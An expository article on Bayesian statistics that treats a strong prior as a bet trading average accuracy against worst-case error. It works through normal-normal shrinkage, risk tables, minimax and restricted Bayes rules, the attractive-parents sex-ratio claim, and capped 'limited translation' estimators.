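# Strong priors as bets: how the choice of a Bayesian prior trades average accuracy against the risk of being wrong

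## What a prior is, and in what sense a strong one is a bet

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that describes how plausible an analyst considers each value of an unknown quantity before taking the data into account. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to produce the updated distribution, called the posterior. Most reasonable priors lead to nearly the same posterior when data are plentiful, but the choice of prior can determine the answer when data are scarce. In that case, a strongly informative prior, meaning one concentrated enough to move the estimate noticeably, makes estimates more accurate on average if it fits the world. If it does not fit, the estimates can be badly off and still look precise.

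Suppose someone starts a new job and wants to know θ, the true average length of the bus ride in minutes. Bus routes of this length in the same city average about 30 minutes, and nearly all of them average between 20 and 40, so a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation 5 is a fair prior for θ. Single rides vary with the traffic, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes around the route's average. The first four rides average 42 minutes.

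The other ingredient is the likelihood: the probability of the observed data under each possible value of θ. Four rides averaging 42 minutes would be unremarkable if θ were 40 and close to a miracle if θ were 20. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two ingredients together:

p(θ | y) = p(θ) × p(y | θ) / p(y)

Here y stands for the data, p(θ) for the prior, p(y | θ) for the likelihood and p(θ | y) for the posterior. The divisor p(y) is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and it makes the posterior probabilities sum to one. The lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* derive the result for normal distributions, where the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the data mean. The prior's weight is 1/τ², where τ is the prior's standard deviation, and the data's weight is n/σ², where n is the number of observations and σ their standard deviation. For the bus,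 both weights equal 0.04, so the estimate is halfway between the two means, at 36 minutes, with a posterior standard deviation of about 3.5 minutes. Statisticians call the move from 42 towards 30 shrinkage.

### Where the bet comes in

Bayes' theorem can also describe a betting pool with one gambler for each possible value of θ. Each gambler starts with a purse equal to the prior probability of his value and bets all of it, dividing it among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities his value predicts. When the data arrive, the payout multiplies his purse by p(y | θ) / p(y). He gains money if p(y | θ) is higher than p(y), the probability the pool as a whole gave the data, and loses money if it is lower. The purses always total one, and each gambler's final purse is the posterior probability of his value.

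A prior is a bet because its total probability is fixed, so putting more weight on some values leaves less for others. Suppose a second rider has a more cautious prior, with the same centre as the bus rider's but a standard deviation of 10. The narrower prior has twice the density of the cautious one at θ = 30, but only about one two-hundredth of its density at θ = 50. If the route takes about half an hour, the rider with the narrower prior gets a better estimate from four rides, but if it takes 50 minutes, that rider will go on underestimating it for much longer.

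A cautious, wide prior also has a drawback. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can often only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, consider a quantity of around one and a prior centred on zero. Increasing the prior's standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 hardly changes the posterior, but it reduces the probability that the model gave to the observed data about tenfold, because the same total probability is spread over a range ten times as wide.

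Some Bayesians mean "bet" literally. Gelman and colleagues describe an ideal case in which the analyst would be willing to act and wager on the prior's probabilities. "Dutch book" arguments defend the rules of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them would accept a set of bets that loses whatever happens. Andrew Gelman finds these arguments unappealing. *Betting, Bookies and Bayes* (2012) quotes his objection that "a bet is a game not a decision", since a second player has to offer the bets. In a looser sense, which doesn't require a second player, a prior is a bet because the analyst gives some values more probability than others, and the true value may or may not be among the favoured ones.

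### Measuring what the bet wins and loses

To compare priors, statisticians first need a price for mistakes. A loss function L(θ, a) gives the cost of answering a when the truth is θ; for estimates the usual choice is the squared error, (a − θ)². The risk of a method d is its expected loss at one fixed true value, averaged over the data it might see:

R(θ, d) = E[L(θ, d(y)) | θ]

Under squared error, the risk equals the variance plus the square of the bias. The bias, E[d(y) | θ] − θ, is the method's average answer minus the truth. The variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average from one sample to the next. The plain average of four bus rides has no bias but a lot of variance. The shrunken estimate has less variance but is biased towards 30, which adds more to the risk the further θ is from 30.

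Risk is therefore a curve, with one number for each possible truth, and the curves for two methods often cross. Two common measures reduce a curve to a single number. Average risk (also called Bayes risk) averages the curve using a stated distribution over θ. Worst-case risk is the curve's highest point, and a minimax method makes that point as low as possible.

*Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* illustrates this with two urns. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls. Urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Someone draws a ball from one of the urns, and a player who sees only its colour has to name the urn. Naming Urn 2 when the ball came from Urn 1 brings a loss of 10, and the opposite mistake a loss of 6. A player who thinks the urns equally likely does best on average by naming Urn 1 for a green ball and Urn 2 otherwise. The minimax player does the same, except that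 for a blue ball they name Urn 1 with probability 9/22. A player who is 90% sure of Urn 1 before the draw does best on average by naming Urn 1 whatever the colour.

| Player's rule | Risk if Urn 1 | Risk if Urn 2 | Average risk, urns 50–50 | Average risk, urns 90–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for a 50–50 prior | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Minimax | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Best for a 90–10 prior | 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

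The third player's prior is so strong that the ball's colour never changes the decision. If Urn 1 is the source nine times in ten, this player's average risk is barely a quarter of the minimax player's. But when the ball comes from Urn 2, the player incurs the full loss of 6, whatever the colour.

### Strong compared with what?

Practitioners sort priors roughly by how much they rule out. A flat prior gives every value equal weight. A weakly informative prior excludes absurd values and leaves the rest to the data. A strongly informative prior concentrates on a fairly narrow region. The blog Healthcare Economist summarises a finer, five-step scale from the developers of the statistical software Stan, for quantities scaled to be around one in size. The steps are a flat prior; normal priors centred on zero with standard deviations of a million, 10 and 1; and a specific informative prior, such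 as a normal with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2.

Such a scale is only a rule of thumb, because a prior that is strong relative to four observations can be negligible relative to four thousand. A prior's effective sample size quantifies this comparison. In a medical setting, *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (2019) defines it as the number of patients whose data would carry as much information as the prior. For a normal prior, it equals σ²/τ². The bus rider's prior is equivalent to 100/25 = 4 rides, so four real rides moved the estimate halfway. After a hundred rides averaging 42 minutes, the same prior would lower the estimate by less than half a minute. For a proportion, such as the share of patients who recover, the standard prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which is equivalent to a + b observations.

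Outside these textbook pairings, a prior's effective sample size can depend on how it is defined. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) applies the competing definitions to normal data with a heavy-tailed prior (a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom) and gets 33, 67 and 133 observations for the same prior. The paper proposes choosing between definitions by testing whether the expected effective sample size of the posterior after N new observations equals the prior's plus N. Of the definitions compared, only the paper's own, which gives 67, passes. *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) extends the idea of effective sample size to networks of correlated variables, where one parameter of the usual prior corresponds to the size of the earlier study behind it.

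The strength of a prior is relative. Gelman and colleagues argue that nobody can judge a prior's influence without the likelihood, and they illustrate this with a published claim, based on a survey of about 3,000 people, that beautiful parents have more daughters. The share of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the most attractive parents than among the rest, with a standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples) of 3.3 points. With a flat prior, the probability that the difference is real and in that direction is 99.2%. But the human sex ratio is extremely stable, and known differences between groups reach only about half a point. With a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which they call weakly informative, the estimate falls from 8 points to 0.2. With a fully informative prior, whose standard deviation is 0.1 points, it falls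 to 0.007.

Measured by effective sample size, those two priors carry as much information as about 44 and 1,090 surveys of this kind, so the "weakly informative" one overwhelms the data here. A sample of 3,000 respondents is large enough to detect a real difference of 5 points or more, so the flat prior would have done no harm on another question with a difference that large.

A prior's influence also depends on which data are observed, not just how many. Gelman and colleagues mention 75 trials with a yes-or-no outcome. If 40 succeed, any mild prior gives practically the same answer. If all 75 succeed, a beta prior with a = b = 1 puts the failure rate at about 1.3%, and one with a = b = ½ puts it at about 0.7%. Switching from the first prior to the second roughly halves the estimate, even though each is worth two observations or fewer. In *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact*, Jones, Trangucci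 and Chen (2020) distinguish how much information a prior contains from its effect on the analysis at hand. Their measures of that effect are conditioned on the observed data and can vary a great deal from one dataset to the next.

If a prior's effect depends on the data, an analyst is tempted to look at the data before choosing the prior. Gelman and colleagues imagine a study that yields an estimate of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2. An analyst who finds 0.3 sensible and centres the prior there counts the same evidence twice. If the analyst instead finds 0.3 too high and centres the prior on −0.3, the prior offsets the evidence and prevents the analyst from learning from it. Gelman and colleagues accept that analysts revise priors in practice, but anyone who adds an informative prior after seeing the result has to justify it on other grounds.

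### The flat prior is a bet too

A flat prior is also a bet, although many statisticians have regarded it as objective and, for normal data, it reproduces the ordinary confidence interval. Gelman's standard counterexample, which he repeats in the blog post *What's wrong with Bayes*, is an estimated effect exactly one standard error above zero. If the true effect were zero, chance would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about a third of the time. Yet under a flat prior the posterior is a normal curve centred on the estimate, with 84% of it above zero. That amounts to odds of about 5 to 1 that the effect is positive, based on data hardly distinguishable from noise. Gelman writes that anyone who went around offering such odds would go bankrupt.

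Several of Gelman's readers disagreed, with good reason. Any prior that is roughly level for a few standard errors around the estimate gives about the same odds, and if true values really are spread that widely, the bet is fair. One commenter described measuring an object that looks about an inch long with a gauge thousands of times finer than the eye. If the gauge reads an inch plus one standard error, 5 to 1 are the right odds that the object is longer than an inch. Another pointed out that the estimate in Gelman's example fits a true effect of two standard errors just as well as it fits zero. Gelman replied that a prior of this kind is "really strong" because it makes very large effects likely.

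The disagreement here is about how large true effects are relative to the noise in the studies people actually run, not about the mathematics. A prior spread evenly from −10 to +10 standard errors implies that half of all true effects are larger than five standard errors in one direction or the other. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) estimated the distribution of true effects from 23,747 randomised trials in the Cochrane Database, a large collection of medical reviews, and found a median of 0.84 standard errors.

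*A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) fitted a distribution to 23,551 of these trials. That distribution implies that an estimate exactly one standard error from zero has the right sign about 76% of the time, so fair odds are about 3 to 1 rather than 5 to 1. A gambler who staked $5 to win $1 on the sign of each of a hundred such estimates would expect to win about $76 and lose about $120.

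An earlier theoretical result gives almost the same figure. In *A default prior for regression coefficients*, van Zwet (2018) shows that no single-peaked prior symmetric around zero gives more confidence in the sign of an effect than the flat prior. As a default, he recommends a normal prior whose standard deviation equals the standard error, which lowers the 84% to 76%. This prior is neutral about the sign of the effect but not about its size.

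How bad a bet the flat prior is depends on the field. In *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, van Zwet and Gelman (2020) write that the flat prior "carries information just like any other". They fitted separate distributions to 86 replications of psychology experiments and to 178 late-stage, placebo-controlled drug trials. Their fits imply that a result one standard error from zero has the right sign about 74% of the time in the psychology studies and 82% in the drug trials, so the flat prior's odds of 5 to 1 are close to fair for the drug trials.

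## How a strong prior lowers average error, and where it starts to lose

The bus rider's prior lowered the estimate from 42 minutes to 36. Whether this made the estimate more accurate depends on how far the route's true average is from the prior's centre of 30 minutes. When the prior and the data are both normally distributed, a few lines of algebra give the exact distance at which the prior stops helping.

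Take one measurement x from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation σ, and a normal prior for θ with mean μ₀ and standard deviation τ. (The average of n observations counts as one measurement with variance σ²/n.) The posterior mean is again a weighted average, with w as the data's share:

wx + (1 − w)μ₀, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Let d = θ − μ₀ be the distance from the prior's centre to the truth. Subtracting θ from the estimate leaves the error:

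w(x − θ) − (1 − w)d

The term w(x − θ) is noise with variance w²σ², and (1 − w)d is the size of the bias. Variance plus squared bias gives

risk = w²σ² + (1 − w)²d²

The raw measurement has risk σ² wherever the truth lies. The prior therefore helps when (1 − w)²d² < (1 − w²)σ². Dividing by (1 − w)² gives d² < σ²(1 + w)/(1 − w), and putting in the definition of w turns this into

d² < σ² + 2τ²

In the bus example, the average of four rides and the prior both have a variance of 25, so the prior helps if the true average is within √75, or about 8.7, minutes of 30. Lecture slides from Duke University mention an extreme estimator that equals 5 whatever the data. By the formula, even that estimator has a lower average error than the raw measurement if the truth is within one σ of 5. Ridge regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero, can predict better than ordinary regression because it also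 accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance.

Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, trace this way of comparing estimators to a 1994 paper by Samaniego and Reneau, who used the break-even condition to find how much weight a given prior guess can get before it does worse than the raw data. However bad the guess, a small enough positive weight on it improves on the raw data. A guess three standard errors from the truth still helps if the data get more than 80% of the weight. A Bayesian loses only by being both "misguided" and "stubborn", that is, by giving a poor guess too much weight. But with a guess that far off, even the ideal weight lowers the risk by only 10%, and nobody can pick the ideal weight without knowing how bad the guess is.

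### A prior worth four observations

Let σ = 1 and τ = 0.5. The prior then carries as much information as four observations, so the single real observation gets a weight of 0.2. The last column of the table gives the coverage of the usual 95% posterior interval, which is how often the interval contains the true value over repeated samples.

| Distance d from the prior's centre to the truth | Risk with the prior | Risk of the raw measurement | Coverage of the 95% posterior interval |
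|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 65% |
| 1.22 | 1.00 | 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 2.60 | 1 | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 5.80 | 1 | practically zero |

If the prior correctly describes the spread of true values, d² averages τ² = 0.25, so the average risk is 0.04 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.20, a fifth of the raw measurement's risk. Only about 1.4% of true values then lie beyond the break-even distance.

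If the true values have a standard deviation of s but the analyst still assumes 0.5, the average risk becomes 0.04 + 0.64s². At s = 1, the prior understates the spread by half and about 22% of true values lie beyond the break-even point, but the average risk is 0.68, still below the raw measurement's 1. A correct prior would give 0.50. At s = 2, the average risk is 2.6, compared with 1 for the raw measurement and 0.8 for a correct prior. A misplaced centre also raises the average risk by increasing the average of d². If the spread is right but the centre is off by 1, the average of d² rises to 1.25 and the average risk to 0.84, which is still lower than the raw measurement's.

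Making a prior too narrow can raise average risk much more than making it too wide. An analyst who assumes a standard deviation of 2 when the truth is 0.5 has an average risk of 0.65, well above the ideal 0.20 but still better than using no prior. Assuming 0.5 when the truth is 2 produces the average risk of 2.6 given above. A correctly centred prior that is too wide never does worse on average than the raw measurement, so in this setting an analyst unsure of the spread has good reason to choose a wider prior.

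Neath and Langenfeld report an experiment in which Samaniego asked 99 students to guess what share of the first words on the 758 pages of an edition of Somerset Maugham's *Of Human Bondage* had six or more letters. Each student also said how much weight the guess should get against a random sample of ten pages. The true share was 30%. Of the 99 estimators that combined these priors with the sample, 88 had a lower risk than the sample proportion alone. One student guessed 73%, almost three standard errors off, but gave the data 80% of the weight, so the resulting estimator still had a lower risk.

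However, the students were compared with a weak estimate. A proportion from ten pages has a standard error of 14.5 percentage points, and 66 of the students could have done better with their guess alone. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary background knowledge is more informative than ten noisy observations, at least on a familiar subject, but it provides little evidence about how priors compare with a hundred observations.

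A proportion also limits how wrong a prior can be, since the truth has to lie between 0 and 1. *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* (2026) gives the risk for a beta prior with parameters a and b and n yes-or-no observations:

risk = {nθ(1 − θ) + (a(1 − θ) − bθ)²} / (n + a + b)²

With n = 100 and a = b = 5, the posterior mean's risk is 0.0021 for every θ. The raw proportion's risk is 0.0025 at θ = 0.5 and falls to zero at either end, so the prior lowers risk between about 0.29 and 0.71 and raises it outside that range, by at most 0.0021. With a = b = 50, the risk drops to 0.0006 at θ = 0.5 but rises to 0.0625 at the ends. In the normal case, the added risk has no upper limit unless the analyst imposes one.

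### False confidence

A strong prior can also make the interval around an estimate misleading, which the risk column of the table does not show. Here the posterior standard deviation is √w × σ, about 0.45, so the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.88, whatever the data. If the prior is centred on 0 and the truth is 3, the estimate averages 0.6 and the interval typically runs from about −0.3 to 1.5. That interval misses the truth by a wide margin, yet it is less than half as wide as the one the raw measurement would have given.

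If the prior is correct, the interval covers the truth 95% of the time on average, more often near the centre and less often further out. Coverage drops below 95% once d passes about 0.68, well before the prior starts to increase the estimate's risk at 1.22. A mildly wrong prior can therefore improve the estimates but make the intervals cover the truth too rarely. When s = 1, the prior lowers the average risk from 1 to 0.68, but average coverage is only 71%.

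The intervals from Samaniego's students show the same split on a smaller scale. Neath and Langenfeld scored them with a rule that penalizes an interval for its length and for how far it misses the truth, and 90 of the 99 beat the standard confidence interval. Fourteen of those 90 had coverage below 95%, with the lowest at 69%. Whether those 14 are really better depends on whether a near miss is nearly as good as a hit. It probably is for a guess about word lengths, but a drug regulator, who has to say yes or no, might disagree.

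*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) states formally that, over repeated use, Bayesian intervals contain the true value at the stated rate if the true values come from the same distribution as the prior, and may not if they come from another. The paper connects this with the false confidence theorem, which Balch, Martin and Ferson proved in 2019. According to the theorem, if the truth is one fixed value, then for any prior that is spread out at all, there are false statements to which the posterior will often give high probability.

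On its own, the theorem is less alarming than its name suggests, because it applies to flat priors too. With a flat prior and σ = 1, the posterior always gives at least 99% probability to the false claim that θ is more than 0.01 from its true value, because a band that narrow never holds much probability. Few analysts would ask about such a band. The failure in the table is more serious because it affects the interval that analysts usually report.

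The simulations by Liu and colleagues are more informative about practice. They fitted regressions to 100 observations, with either a strong prior (a Student-t distribution with scale 0.5) or a weak one (scale 25) on every coefficient. When the true coefficients came from the strong prior, its intervals contained them as often as they should. When the coefficients were fixed numbers, both priors could produce intervals that missed too often, and with three predictor terms the strong prior was slightly worse. With ten terms, the weak prior's joint regions for all the coefficients missed the true values far too often, even when the strong prior was correct. In a different model, factor analysis, the standard intervals were mostly reliable with both priors, and Liu and colleagues conclude that common Bayesian practice is "not always problematic". So intervals can miss too often even with a wide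 prior, and they can still be reliable when the prior is somewhat wrong.

### How more data loosen the prior's hold

After n observations, the prior worth four observations has a weight of 4/(n + 4), and the bias it adds shrinks in proportion to that weight. The table shows the bad case, d = 3, as n grows.

| Observations | Risk with the prior | Risk of the raw average | Coverage of the 95% posterior interval |
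|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.80 | 1 | practically zero |
| 4 | 2.31 | 0.25 | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.010 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 0.00113 | 0.00100 | 93% |

The wrong prior's risk falls steadily as observations accumulate, but it compares worst with the raw average at about four observations, where its risk is nine times as high. Four observations carry as much information as the prior, which is enough to give a decent estimate on their own but too little to outweigh the prior. Coverage recovers slowly. After a hundred observations, which carry 25 times as much information as the prior, the interval still misses the true value about one time in five.

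More data also narrows the range in which the prior helps, because with n observations it helps only when d² < σ²/n + 2τ². For this prior, the limit on |d| falls from 1.22 with one observation towards 0.71 with very many. With that much data the two estimates nearly coincide, so the choice between them hardly matters.

This recovery assumes that the likelihood is correct. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that a prior's influence fades as the sample grows, but more data generally does not fix a wrong model of how the data arose.

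### Attractive parents and their daughters

A strong prior would have prevented the mistaken claim, mentioned earlier, that attractive parents have more daughters. Satoshi Kanazawa, who made the claim, reasoned that if good looks help daughters reproduce more than they help sons, natural selection might make attractive parents more likely to have girls. According to Discover's *Do Beautiful Parents Have More Daughters?*, 56% of the most attractive people in Kanazawa's survey had a daughter first, against 48% of everyone else. Gelman (2013), in *Of beauty, sex, and power*, reports that the result was 2.44 standard errors from zero, which would normally count as statistically significant.

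Part of the problem was unrelated to priors. The survey had five grades of looks, so comparing the top grade with all the others was one choice among several, and Gelman writes in a reply to letters in American Scientist (2009) that the pattern was not significant when analysed correctly. Even if it had been, the size of the effect would have been a reason for doubt. Factors such as ethnicity, maternal age and season of birth are associated with known differences of up to half a point, according to the blog post *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015). The largest shift Gelman cites is 3%, for famine.

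The sceptical prior was safe here. With a standard deviation of half a point, it gives the survey about 2% of the weight. By the break-even formula, it does better than the raw figure unless the true difference exceeds 3.4 points, which is more than even a famine produces. If the true difference is half a point, the typical error (the square root of the risk) is about 0.5 points with the prior and 3.3 without it.

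In a survey this noisy, the raw difference has to reach about 6.5 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the real difference is at most one point, any significant result will be at least six times too large or have the wrong sign.

The plausible range can also come from how much individuals vary. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, recommend thinking about how an effect is distributed before guessing its average. Hjort (2026), in *Overdispersed and Markovian Children*, analysed 38,495 families in nineteenth-century Saxony with at least eight children each, and estimated that the chance of a girl varies between couples with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. With that much variation, an average gap of 8 points would mean that the typical attractive couple had a higher chance of a girl than about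 93% of other couples, so looks would have to be one of the main things that decide a baby's sex.

### Would the same prior hide a real surprise?

If the gap really were 8 points, the prior would keep the estimate far too low for a long time. A survey four times as large as Kanazawa's that again found 8 points would have a result nearly five standard errors from zero, yet the posterior estimate would be 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 1.6. It would take about 130,000 respondents to bring the estimate halfway to the truth. *Beautiful British parents have more daughters*, Kanazawa's replication, finds the same pattern in the National Child Development Study, a British cohort. If the replication had matched the original in size and result, the two together would have raised the estimate only to about 0.35 points.

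Gelman answers in American Scientist that large census databases might be able to detect such tiny effects. Birth records do outweigh strong priors. Suppose an analyst starts with a prior for the share of girls centered on 50%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. That prior carries as much weight as data on 10,000 children. Hjort calculates that a 95% chance of detecting that the true share of girls is 48.5% and not 50% requires 14,433 children. The Saxon data cover 307,928 children, of whom 48.44% were girls, and the analyst's prior would move that estimate only to 48.49%.

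A sample large enough to outweigh the prior can still mislead. In 2025 Wang and colleagues reported, from a study of about 58,000 American families, that sex at birth is not a coin toss. Among families with at least three children, the first three were all of the same sex in 27.5% of cases, where independent births would give 25.1%. A sceptical prior worth 10,000 families would have removed less than a third of that excess. Lok and Schnitzer (2025), in *Sex at birth could well be a biological coin toss*, traced the excess to parents' decisions about whether to have another child. Couples with two children of the same sex went on to have a third 42.6% of the time, and couples with one of each 35.4%. Once this is allowed for, independent births would give 27.4%, almost exactly the observed figure. The sceptics were right, but showing it took a better model of the data, and no prior on the size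 of the effect could have replaced that. Some of the spread between Saxon couples may have a similar cause, since Hjort's families had all gone on to have eight children. If so, couples really differ by less than 5.4 points, and a gap of 8 is even harder to believe.

The objection still has some force for attractiveness. Birth registers record the sex of millions of children but not their parents' looks, so the prior practically decides the question until there are attractiveness ratings for a hundred thousand parents. Relying on the prior is a reasonable bet here because three centuries of birth statistics support it. Most fields have no comparable record. In those fields, it is hard to defend a normal prior's shrinking a raw estimate by the same proportion even when it is five standard errors from the prior mean. Heavy-tailed priors shrink the estimate proportionally less as the conflict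 with the data grows, and a cap on how far the final estimate may move from the data limits the error from a wrong prior more directly.

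## Limiting the worst loss while keeping most of the average gain

An analyst who trusts the prior will use the rule with the lowest average risk, which under squared error is the posterior mean, while one who wants no prior can use the minimax rule, which for one measurement with normal noise is the raw measurement. No rule can keep its worst-case risk below σ², because that risk is at least as high as the rule's average risk, and the lowest possible average risk under a normal prior, τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²), approaches σ² as the prior widens. With σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the posterior mean has an average risk of 0.20 but no limit on its worst-case risk, while the raw measurement has a risk of 1 whatever the true value.

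A minimax rule minimizes the worst-case risk, however unlikely the worst case is. For a proportion, the minimax rule is the posterior mean under a beta prior with a = b = √n/2. With 100 observations, that is the prior with a = b = 5, whose risk was the same for every θ. With 10,000 observations, the minimax rule has lower risk than the raw proportion only if the true proportion is between about 0.43 and 0.57, and even at 0.5 its risk is just 2% lower. If the true proportion is 0.1, the minimax rule's risk is 2.7 times that of the raw proportion.

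### Every admissible rule has a prior behind it

The minimax rule for a proportion is also a Bayes rule, which is an example of a more general result. Statisticians call a rule admissible if no other rule has a risk at least as low for every true value and lower for some. In the 1940s Abraham Wald proved that under fairly general conditions every admissible rule is the Bayes rule for some prior or a limit of such rules, a result known as the complete class theorem. Anyone using a rule outside the class of Bayes rules and their limits can switch to one inside it without increasing the risk for any true value. The raw measurement belongs to this class because it is the limit of the posterior mean as a normal prior gets wider.

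The two urns show why the theorem holds. Each way of playing has one risk if the ball came from Urn 1 and another if it came from Urn 2, so it can be plotted as a point on a graph. Players may randomise, which makes the set of points convex, and the admissible rules lie along its lower left edge. The slope of a straight line that touches the edge at some point gives the prior odds for which that point is best. The minimax rule is a best rule for someone who gives Urn 1 a probability of 6/11. This is the least favourable prior, the one for which the best rule's average risk is highest.

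The theorem doesn't help choose a prior, because every rule on the edge is admissible. Even the estimator that always returns 5 is admissible, since no other rule can match its zero risk when the truth is 5. The prior behind a rule may also be one that nobody would believe. The minimax prior for a proportion carries as much weight as 10 observations in a study of 100 and 100 in a study of 10,000, although the size of a study is not evidence about the proportion.

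### A ceiling on the worst case

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed that the analyst first decide how far the worst-case risk may exceed the minimax value. Among the rules within that limit, the analyst picks the one with the lowest average risk under a guessed prior "suggested by previous experience". They call this rule a restricted Bayes solution.

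The player who is 90% sure of Urn 1, and so always names it, has an average risk of 0.6 and a worst-case risk of 6. The minimax player's risk is 2.2 whichever urn the ball came from. If the worst-case risk is capped at 3.6, the best rule for the same prior is to name Urn 2 for a red ball and Urn 1 otherwise. Its risk is 1.0 if the ball came from Urn 1 and 3.6 if it came from Urn 2, so its average risk is 1.26. Compared with always naming Urn 1, this rule gives up about 40% of the average advantage over the minimax rule and removes more than 60% of the excess worst-case risk.

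The same rule also follows from doubting the prior openly. Suppose the player gives the 90–10 prior a weight of only 70%, and for the remaining 30% allows any prior whatever. Statisticians call this an ε-contamination set: all priors of the form (1 − ε)G₀ + εH, where G₀ is the stated prior, H is any distribution and ε is the share of doubt. An opponent who wanted to hurt the player would put all of H on the urn where the player's rule does worse. The highest average risk over the whole set is therefore

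(1 − ε) × (average risk under G₀) + ε × (worst-case risk)

With ε = 0.3, the weighted sum of average and worst-case risk is 2.22 for always naming Urn 1, 2.18 for the minimax rule and 1.96 for the rule in between, which is the lowest value any rule can reach. The two approaches agree because minimising this sum amounts to minimising average risk under a ceiling on worst-case risk, with a lower ceiling corresponding to a larger ε. The solution is the Bayes rule for the least favourable prior in the set, which here gives Urn 1 a probability of 63%, so a player who is 90% sure of Urn 1 but has 30% doubt about that figure should play as if 63% sure.

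### Following the prior only so far

For a normal mean, the exact restricted Bayes rule is hard to compute. In 1985 the statistician James Berger called it "extremely messy and difficult to work with" (quoted in Koenker and Gu 2026, *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*). Efron and Morris had proposed a much simpler alternative in 1971, the limited translation rule. The estimate is the posterior mean if that is within a chosen distance M of the measurement. Otherwise, the estimate is the measurement shifted by M towards the prior mean.

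In the bus example, where the four rides averaged 42 minutes, a cap of five minutes would raise the estimate from 36 to 37. If the rides had averaged 60 minutes, the cap would raise the estimate from the posterior mean of 45 to 55.

With σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the posterior mean lies four fifths of the way from the measurement to the prior mean. A cap of M = 1 on this shift therefore applies whenever the measurement is more than 1.25 from the prior mean.

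| Distance from the prior mean to the truth | Risk of the posterior mean | Risk with the cap, M = 1 | Risk of the raw measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 1.22 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 1.51 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.80 | 1.92 | 1 |
| 5 | 16.04 | 2.00 | 1 |

If the prior is right, the cap raises the average risk from 0.20 to about 0.29. The risk at the prior mean quadruples, because noise alone carries the measurement past 1.25 about a fifth of the time, and the cap then limits how much the prior can correct it. But the cap also lowers the worst-case risk from unlimited to 2.

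The limit of 2 is an instance of a general bound, σ² + M². To see where it comes from, write the capped estimate as x + g(x), where g(x) is the correction that the prior makes to the measurement. Expanding the squared error gives

risk = E[(x − θ)²] + E[g(x)²] + 2E[(x − θ)g(x)]

The first term is σ². The second is at most M², since the correction is never larger than M. The third is never positive, because the correction never increases as x rises, so it tends to be lower when noise has pushed x up. The risk is therefore at most σ² + M². Far from the prior mean, the cap applies almost every time, which leaves a constant bias of M and a variance of σ², so the risk approaches the bound. Koenker and Gu prove the same bound with a different argument.

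The cap alone would not guarantee this. A rule that always moved the measurement one unit away from a fixed value would also stay within M = 1 of the data, but its risk at that value would be about 3.6.

The choice of cap sets the trade-off between the worst loss and the average gain. The last column of the next table shows how much of the prior's average gain over the raw measurement each cap keeps if the prior is right.

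| Cap M | Average risk | Worst-case risk | Share of the average gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.29 | 2.00 | 88% |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 3.25 | 97% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 99% |
| none | 0.20 | unlimited | 100% |

The cap lowers the average risk even when the prior is only moderately wrong. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1, twice the prior's standard deviation, a cap of M = 1 lowers the average risk from 0.68 to 0.57, not far from the 0.50 that a correct prior would give. If their standard deviation is 2, the cap lowers the risk from 2.6 to 1.03, so an analyst with a badly overconfident prior does only slightly worse than one with no prior.

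A cap can limit the worst-case risk even for a prior that puts all its probability on a single value. In an example from *Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) with a cap of about half a standard deviation, the risk is 0.42 when the truth is exactly zero and never exceeds about 1.25. By contrast, the risk of the Bayes rule for a flat prior confined to a fixed interval "explodes" as the truth moves away from that interval.

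### What the cap cannot tell apart

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried the rule on 18 baseball players. They used each player's first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season to predict his batting average for the rest of the season. They estimated their prior from all 18 players, and it pulled each average almost four fifths of the way towards the group's. In theory, this method's risk for a single unusual player could be 4.6 times that of the raw average. Limiting the pull to 0.68 standard deviations lowered that figure to 1.52 and kept 80% of the expected gain in accuracy.

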